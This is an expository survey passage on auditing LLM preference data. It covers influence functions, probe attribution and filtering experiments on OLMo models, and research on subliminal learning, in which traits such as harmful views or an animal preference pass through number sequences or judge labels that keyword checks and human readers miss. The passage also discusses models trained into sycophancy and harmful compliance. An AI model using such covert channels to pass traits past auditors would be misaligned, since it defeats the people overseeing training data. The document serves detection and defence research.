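The filtering results are the most informative because they test whether the suspicious pairs caused the behaviours. To reduce invented links, the researchers removed the 9,732 pairs (3.75% of the dataset) whose chosen answers contained a web address. The model still wrote almost ten times as many invented links as before DPO. Removing the cluster of fan-fiction prompts left the corresponding behaviour slightly stronger than ordinary DPO did, and the same happened with the cluster of prompts about benchmarks. In its announcement, Goodfire promises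 to trace each behaviour to the data responsible for it. For these three behaviours, the method found pairs that looked responsible, but most of the effect came from elsewhere.

The model may have learned something more general from the rest of the data. If chosen answers tend to be more detailed and more willing, a model that learns to write detailed answers may add links when someone asks for resources, even if it has seen no preferred answer with a link. Bhalla and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They also suggest that the data contained too few clear examples for the fixes to work on.

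To support the second explanation, they showed that reward shaping works well on traits with a clear signal. They used it to amplify a poetic tone in about 6,400 creative-writing pairs. The model gained 40 Elo points on a writing test, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model, and its other abilities hardly changed. But the filter for links covered more pairs than this experiment used, so scarcity alone does not explain why the links survived. Amplifying a trait may also be easier than removing one, because the extra term can supply a signal that the labels lack.

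Amplifying a trait across the whole dataset can make the model less accurate. At the highest setting, amplifying playfulness this way lowered the model's average accuracy by 10.7 points and its score on a set of logic puzzles from 25.5% to almost zero.

### How far do independent checks go?

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made both Dolci and Tulu 3, published an account of Goodfire's work (Ai2, 2026). Ai2 accepts that preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, which an earlier test of the values Olmo 3 7B expresses had also indicated. It is more cautious than Goodfire, saying that the company traced part of the problem to individual pairs. But Ai2 reports no replication, and it has an interest in a study that shows what its open data makes possible. Ai2's openness is more useful than its account, because it lets anyone train the same model with and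 without a suspicious cluster.

A different method gives some idea of how hard such predictions are in general. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run a dataset through a model, record the model's internal activity at the end of each example, and average it. They then add a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answers test questions, and treat the answers as a forecast of what it would say after training on the dataset. This takes about a fifth of the computing time of training.

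They tested it on ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, so there were no preference pairs. Each dataset was designed to give the model a favourite animal, place or leader without mentioning it. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, these are the shares of answers that named the intended favourite:

| Intended favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
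| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast got the direction right in three of four cases, but it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and missed the collapse for New York. Even the good forecasts may make the method look more accurate than it is, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the trained model, an auditor could not choose that multiple before training.

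They also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on each of four harmless-looking or code datasets. The rate rose in all four cases, as forecast, but always predicting a rise would have done equally well. The forecast was wrong about which dataset would raise the rate most. It predicted the largest increase, from 40.8% to 52.1%, for ordinary instructions that never mention safety, but the actual rate after that training was 44.9%. Training on secure code produced the largest actual increase, to 47.9%.

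## How can a bias be traced to the examples that cause it?

The pairs that look responsible for a bias may not cause it, as Bhalla and colleagues found when they removed the pairs with web links. The surest way to measure one pair's effect is to train the model with and without it, but doing this for each of 15,000 pairs would take 15,001 training runs. Influence functions estimate all those effects from a single trained model.

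### Influence functions

Suppose a developer gave one training example slightly more weight and trained the model again. The example's influence is the rate at which the loss on a chosen validation set would change as that weight grew. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to a preference pair d:

influence(d) = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

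- ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on the pair, which gives the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that loss fastest. Training moves them the opposite way.
- ∇L_val is the same gradient for the total loss on the validation set.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place and one example can hardly move them. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, takes this into account.

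A pair has a positive influence if giving it more weight would raise the validation loss. Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradient is −3 on the pair and 2 on the validation set, and the curvature is 4. The influence is −2 · ¼ · (−3) = 1.5. Training on the pair raises the parameter, but lowering it would reduce the validation loss. Removing the pair from a dataset of 15,000 pairs would reduce that loss by about 1.5 / 15,000, or 0.0001.

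For a reward model, the gradient on a pair is

∇ℓ(d) = −(1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) · (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected))

A pair that the model already ranks confidently therefore has little influence, and swapping its labels reverses the direction of its pull.

Large models need approximations because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. Min and colleagues trained only 42 million parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, but the full Hessian would still have had about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They replaced its inverse with a formula that uses only the pairs' gradients, and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. The computation took about 11 hours for 100,000 pairs, compared with 29 hours without compression.

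The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of large networks. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes classical influence functions as fragile in such models. Many methods leave out the Hessian and compare only the two gradients. An influence score is therefore a prediction, which an auditor can test by removing the highest-ranked pairs and retraining.

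### Finding labels that researchers flipped

To test whether influence could be used to find biased labels, Min and colleagues planted some in Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness data. Each training set had 15,000 pairs. For length bias, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. For sycophancy, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each answer, and the researchers flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic one. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and ranked the pairs by influence.

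The table gives each method's AUC, here the chance that it ranks a random flipped pair above a random unflipped one.

| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation pairs (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

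The comparison omits an obvious baseline, which is to flag every pair whose chosen answer is the longer one. This rule would catch every pair flipped for length, because the chosen answer in those pairs is always longer. It would score roughly 0.64 to 0.70, depending on how often the longer answer was chosen before the flips. Influence scores higher, but its advantage is smaller than it appears from the table.

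GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged which answer was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence found 5.3 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 25.6 points more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the differences were 14.8 and 11.9 points. However, the prompt printed in the paper puts the chosen answer first, so position bias may have led the judges to confirm wrong labels.

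Even the influence ranking produces many false alarms. Catching 80% of the planted flips means also flagging 34% of the other pairs for length and 51% for sycophancy. About one in seven flagged pairs would then be a planted flip for length, and about one in 16 for sycophancy. The ranking is more useful for choosing which pairs to read first than for deleting pairs automatically.

A test on the original labels, with nothing planted, gave more encouraging results. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 pairs ranked most harmful by influence and 100 random pairs, without seeing the labels. With the length validation set, they disagreed with the label on 47 of the top pairs and 13 of the random ones. With the sycophancy set, they disagreed on 55 and 33.

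### The validation set decides what counts as harm

Min and colleagues searched for length flips using 2,629 validation pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic answer. When they searched for length flips using pairs in which the longer answer had won, the AUC fell to 0.202, so the ranking was nearly reversed. With 145 suitable pairs from a different dataset, the AUC was 0.620. The number of pairs mattered less, and about 50 were enough for length and 100 for sycophancy.

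The method therefore can't discover an unknown bias. The auditor has to decide what to look for and collect pairs that show the right preference, ideally with prompts and answers like those in the training data.

A one-sided validation set can also make a repair look better than it is. In the sycophancy experiment, Min and colleagues flipped the labels of the most harmful pairs, 6.26% of all labels, and retrained the reward model. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on the 171 validation pairs but fell from 74% to 68% on 150 pairs in which people had preferred the more sycophantic answer. Over both groups, it rose from 64% to 70%. That gain is probably overstated, because the researchers had used the validation pairs to choose which labels to flip.

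In the length experiment, the repair raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% on pairs where the shorter answer was better, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs where the longer answer was better. Overall accuracy rose only from 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. Even the reward model trained on the original labels scored 49%. That model picked the shorter answer about 58% of the time, regardless of which answer people had preferred, and the repaired model did so about 63% of the time. The repair therefore appears to have strengthened a preference for short answers without making the model better at recognizing good ones.

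Other studies of preference data also give reasons for caution. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, started with about 8,500 human-labelled pairs of summaries and removed the 10% with the most harmful influence scores. The reward model's accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which could be chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used AI-labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. Training on the third of pairs with the most helpful influence scores eventually raised the loss on new pairs, while training on the middle third gave steady improvement. They conclude that the top pairs fit the validation set too closely.

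### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a behaviour that nobody deliberately introduced. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B often complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. It always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request added "no more than 50 words". The checkpoint from just before DPO refused both versions of the request.

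To find the pairs responsible, the researchers built a probe, a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the behaviour. They took 150 prompts where the model trained with DPO complied and the earlier version refused, and ran both models' answers through the earlier version. The probe was the average difference in activity between the complying answers and the refusals. They then computed the difference in activity between the chosen and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs and ranked the pairs by how closely it pointed in the probe's direction.

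*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that similar probe methods are simplified influence functions. They replace the validation loss with a direction in the model's activations, leave out the Hessian, and ignore how the training and test examples interact through the model's parameters. On 1,000 examples, the simplest version took 57 seconds, while ordinary influence functions took 1,161. The simplest version sometimes failed when the training data did not resemble the behaviour, for instance when training on incorrect mathematics solutions made a model express malicious views.

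In the highest-ranked OLMo 2 pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or crude request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers to 120 test prompts by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced them by 78% but slightly lowered accuracy in mathematics. When 30,000 pairs were removed, the probe did better than both GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of each answer and LESS, a method that compares gradients. Both alternatives did better than the probe at the smallest removal size tested.

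Ranking the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts that the probe and gradient methods used, which the GPT-5-mini ranking did not need. To find them, the researchers started with 8,000 prompts and had each model answer every one 100 times with and without the formatting instruction, producing 3.2 million answers for GPT-5-mini to score. The probe also needs a model already trained with DPO, so the audit requires at least one training run first.

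Goodfire suggests that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs. But as with Tülu 3, GPT-4o may just have followed a rubric that did not mention harm. Either way, the labels were inconsistent. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

The researchers achieved the largest reduction, 84%, by dropping every pair that included an answer from any of four of the dataset's 20 generators. If all 20 were equally common, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, far more than the probe's filter removed. The 84% was also the best result among several versions, and each ranking method picked a different set of four generators.

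### When removing the suspects does not help

Refusal may be unusually easy to trace. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied seven behaviours that appeared when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to imitate about 25,000 examples. They ranked the examples with influence functions, probes, comparisons of internal activity and an AI judge, and removed the top 10% or 25%. Only refusal consistently fell more than it did when they removed random examples.

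Removing 10% of the data did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Deleting every bold marker from the training text did not reduce the model's use of bold. Six of the seven behaviours, all but refusal, appeared even when the model trained only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of these behaviours earlier, and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out.

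The same methods had worked much better on a planted problem. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which made 18.7% of the trained model's answers to general questions harmful. Removing the half of the data selected by the probe reduced this to 2.7%, and removing the half selected by the AI judge reduced it to zero. Random removal left it at 13.9%, and influence functions did only slightly better, at 12.2%. Success on planted data, as in Min and colleagues' main experiment, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a bias that arose naturally. Rosser and Lee used a small training run without preference pairs, so results may differ with DPO.

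### What a small trial run can show

Trial training runs can test whether a suspicious group of pairs causes a behaviour. The developer trains a small model three times: on the full dataset, on the dataset without the group, and on the dataset without an equal number of random pairs. If the behaviour decreases only when the suspicious group is removed, the group is at least part of the cause in that model. Goodfire's method of predicting effects without a training run can suggest which groups to test.

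Repeating each run matters because chance differences between runs can hide a small effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained each version of their model 12 times with different random seeds and data orders. Models trained on examples of bad career advice gave harmful answers to about 45% of general questions. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered this to 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

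A small model can predict quite well how a whole dataset will affect a larger one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes from scratch on ten datasets. Across the datasets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model, with 175 times less computation. A 40-million-parameter model was less reliable on two of six tests. They measured loss after initial training, so the results only indirectly support using small models to predict behaviour after preference training.

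Rankings of individual examples carry over less well between models. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 on one dataset and were sometimes negatively correlated on two others. Scores from repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo 3 7B's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than filtering with its own. A developer can therefore use a small model to decide whether a data source needs attention, but should recompute the ranking on the larger model before deleting particular pairs.

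The size of an effect can also change with the model. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, DPO on Dolci clearly increased harmful answers in the larger Olmo model, but the increase in the smaller one was so slight that someone testing only that model could easily have dismissed it as chance. The behaviour that Goodfire traced in OLMo 2 7B was also stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

The developer should first check that the trial model has the behaviour the data might weaken. For example, a model that rarely refuses harmful requests cannot show that the data weakens refusals. A small random sample can also miss a problem caused by a few pairs. Including all the suspicious pairs in the sample makes an effect easier to detect, but the trial will then probably exaggerate the full dataset's effect.

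## Can preference labels carry a bias that is invisible in the text?

Most audits check features of the answers, such as their length, a favourite phrase or a habit of agreeing. Since 2025, laboratory experiments have shown that training data can also pass on a trait that seems unrelated to its content, an effect called subliminal learning. Preference leakage, by contrast, involves a recognizable writing style that the judge favours.

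### Owls in the numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) first described the effect, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that broke the number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

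Worse traits can be passed on the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it express harmful views, and then had it write number sequences. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining sequences gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the controls.

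A short argument shows why this can happen. Suppose the first model, the teacher, differs from the starting model by a small change Δ in its parameters. On any input x, its output differs from the starting model's by about J·Δ, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. If a student starts from the same parameters and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJ·Δ. The overlap between its step and the teacher's change is

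Δ · (JᵀJ·Δ) = |J·Δ|²

This is never negative, whatever x is, so imitating the teacher on numbers tends to pull the student towards the teacher in other respects. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for a single small step. The argument requires a shared starting point, and in their experiments the trait did not pass between models with different starting points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point.

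The effect is also less dependable than the owl result suggests. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that Qwen was the most affected of three models and that Ministral hardly changed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. That explanation seems too strong, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports a larger effect without LoRA, from training only the table that turns tokens into numbers.

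### A judge with a favourite animal

In those experiments, the biased model wrote the training text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a biased judge is enough to transmit a bias. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy, told that it loved cats, lions or pandas, judged them. The continuation it preferred most became the chosen answer, and the one it preferred least became the rejected answer.

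They then trained the neutral model, either by fine-tuning it on the chosen sequences or with DPO on the pairs. As a check, they repeated the training with the labels swapped, which should push the model away from the animal if the labels carry the preference. The table shows how far the model's preference for the animal moved, apparently in percentage points, compared with a control whose judge had no favourite:

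| Judge's favourite | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, swapped | DPO | DPO, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.90 | −0.32 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +1.98 | −0.28 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +1.04 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

Every figure has the expected sign. With DPO, the gap between the runs with normal and swapped labels is about 13 points for cats and lions but only 1.4 for pandas. The two runs for each animal used the same text, so the labels are the obvious explanation for the gap.

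Magistrali and colleagues also repeated the cycle, with the trained models generating new sequences for the judge to label. Fine-tuning widened the gap for all three animals, including from 2.3 to 3.7 points for lions. DPO narrowed it, from 13.3 to 8.2 points for cats, from 13.2 to 9.6 for lions and from 1.4 to 0.2 for pandas. The abstract says that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but they did so only with fine-tuning.

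Each pair can carry up to 4.3 bits, rather than the one bit the paper describes, because the judge also chose which two of the five sequences to keep. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five. The researchers also used an unusual judging method. They took the probabilities the judge assigned to each sequence and subtracted those of a neutral copy to isolate the bias, instead of asking the judge for a verdict.

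When the judge chose between two sequences, as it would in an ordinary pipeline, the effect mostly did not appear. The model trained on normal labels favoured the animal more than the model trained on swapped labels did on 0% of test questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Had the effect been present, these figures would have been well over half. With a judge that had acquired its preference through training, the figures were higher for lions and pandas (58–84%) but not for cats (0–2%).

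A result of 0% is as lopsided as one of 100%, so something in the training consistently moved the model's preference for cats in the wrong direction. This is also a reason for caution about the main results. The reported margins of error reflect 50 rewordings of one question, and the paper reports no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

### Scores instead of labels

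*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) provides firmer evidence, with 8 to 28 pairs of training runs in each setting. Two small models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge, which was a copy of the same model with a favourite animal, scored each attempt. The researchers compared each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal. They used the judge's full score as the reward, without subtracting a neutral judge's score, though it was still a probability rather than a stated verdict.

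The preference reached the student in 18 of 48 settings. In two settings, the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, and the effect disappeared. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animal the student named changed in only two of the settings where the researchers checked, which could be chance.

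Transfer also depended on the judge being a copy of the student. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges that were larger or from another model family, even though those judges' scores reflected their favourite animal just as strongly. In another test, the judge preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student's preferences had shifted measurably in six of 12 settings, but in two of those six they had moved away from the judge's.

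### From numbers to ordinary answers

Some subsets of ordinary preference data can also make a model more sycophantic, although the individual pairs look unrelated to sycophancy. Hu, Koyejo and Potts trained five models from four developers on one such subset. All five became more sycophantic, and more so than when trained on a random subset.

This effect crosses model families, while the number sequences mostly worked between copies of one model. This is probably because ordinary answers differ slightly in warmth, deference and attitude, and many models represent those differences in similar ways. Using a judge unrelated to the student should therefore reduce the risk from signals specific to one model, but it does not protect against these broader ones.

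### Why reading examples does not help

A keyword filter would miss the preference in these datasets because they contain no word for it to match. The number data had no animal names. In the replication with open models, the numbers that appeared most often were the same whether or not the teacher had a favourite animal, so no particular number carried the preference.

The signal can still be a simple statistic. In Kim and Choi's experiments, judges scoring syllables favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges scoring numbers tended to prefer larger or smaller ones. In a large dataset, an auditor who happened to test for number size could detect even a slight preference, but would have no reason to connect it with the judge's animal.

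Language models do no better at finding the bias by reading the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts showed GPT-5.4-mini examples from the animal datasets over 50 rounds, along with scores for its earlier guesses, and asked it to propose instructions that would explain them. It never named the animal in 20 attempts. When the hidden instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7, which is visible in the output, it succeeded in all five attempts.

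### Searching for the prompt that explains the data

The same paper introduces SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which looks for a system prompt that would make an untrained model behave as the dataset teaches. It was developed for data written by a model with a secret instruction. If s* is that instruction, the average loss of the same model under some other prompt s is

loss(s) = H + D(s*, s)

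H is the unavoidable randomness of the teacher's answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the answers under s differ from those under s*. D is zero when s is s*, so the true instruction gives the lowest loss. For preference pairs, SALVE minimizes the DPO loss instead, with the prompted model in place of the trained one and the unprompted model as the reference.

Searching directly through all possible texts is impractical, so SALVE works in three steps:

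1. It puts a block of adjustable numbers where the system prompt would go and tunes them until the model fits the data as well as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the numbers into sentences.
3. It builds the prompt one sentence at a time, testing up to 64 continuations per round on 256 training examples and keeping the four with the lowest loss.

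SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number data. The best competing method identified it in seven runs, and the other seven methods never did. One run of SALVE took about 1.5 hours on a single A100, a common data-centre processor.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts used two subsets of preference data, the one that increases sycophancy and another that makes models express harmful intentions. Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what the data would teach, and a second call to the same model checked whether any guess was right. The score, which is the share of ten such trials that succeeded, averaged 0.65 for sycophancy and 0.75 for harmful intentions. One of the better prompts included the instruction to "agree with every single thing I say".

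An auditor should run the search several times, because single runs are unreliable. Five of the 15 sycophancy runs scored 0.1 or less, and one of those produced instructions for a sarcastic assistant that sends pictures of cats. But for every combination of the five models and two traits, at least one of three runs scored 0.8 or higher.

On random subsets of the same data, all but one of the recovered prompts scored zero for both traits. The exception was an empty prompt, which scored 0.4 for sycophancy. Claude guessed sycophancy in four of ten trials without any evidence, presumably because it is a common fault. A middling sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor should also read the recovered prompt.

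A hit does not mean that a model will learn the trait, since SALVE recovered the animal from data that barely changed the Llama models trained on it. But when the researchers diluted the Qwen data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same point as the trained model began to prefer it.

SALVE misses the bias much more often when it did not come from a written instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts created some teachers by altering the model's internal activity, and SALVE identified the animal in only 22 of 108 runs on their data. In another 36 runs, one of its candidate prompts contained the right animal, but it selected a different prompt that fitted better. Reading the discarded candidates might catch some of these cases, but it would also produce more false alarms.

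In real datasets, nobody has written the bias down, and a single prompt may describe only the most obvious lesson, such as "give detailed answers". All the datasets in the paper were designed to have a hidden effect, so it is unknown how well SALVE works on datasets with accidental biases.

### Does it happen by accident?

None of these experiments showed a working AI judge passing on an unrelated trait through its ordinary verdicts. The closest accidental cases involve the models that wrote the answers.

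Zhong (2026), in *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, fine-tuned models on answers from other developers' chatbots. Olmo 3 32B identified itself as GPT 70.5% of the time after training on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 45.5% after training on answers written by people. Style alone does not seem to explain this. In a follow-up, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, models trained on one model's imitation of another picked up the imitated style but tended to identify as the model that wrote the answers. Both studies trained models directly on written answers, without preference labels.

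The best evidence from a real preference dataset is Blank and colleagues' study of the Olmo 3 data. Training on this data made a model give in to users more often, yet only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversations, and a text search found just 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. The probe method that had traced harmful answers in OLMo 2 did not help, even after the researchers removed 60,000 pairs. Training on 75,000 random pairs from the half of the data that used one fixed large model and one fixed small model matched the effect of the full dataset.

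Blank and colleagues trace it to those two generators. The large one, which wrote the chosen answers, gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO rewards whatever makes an answer more typical of the first model than of the second, so they predicted that the trained model's sycophancy would rise with

log( sycophancy rate of the chosen model / sycophancy rate of the rejected model )

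Across 15 pairs of generators, this quantity accounted for 76% of the variation. The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so a pair with a large gap in sycophancy usually also differed greatly in size and therefore in many other behaviors. The trained model may have learned something more general and visible, such as responding more readily to the user's latest message. Nobody had filtered out everything related to agreement from the data, as Cloud and colleagues did with their number sequences, so the result is better evidence of an unforeseen effect than of a hidden signal.

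The half of the data in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from 23 models produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. In Tülu 3, where a judge also chose among answers from many models, sycophancy fell slightly after DPO. Blank and colleagues therefore recommend generating the chosen and rejected answers with models that have similar rates of sycophancy, which a developer can arrange by testing each model before it writes any answers.
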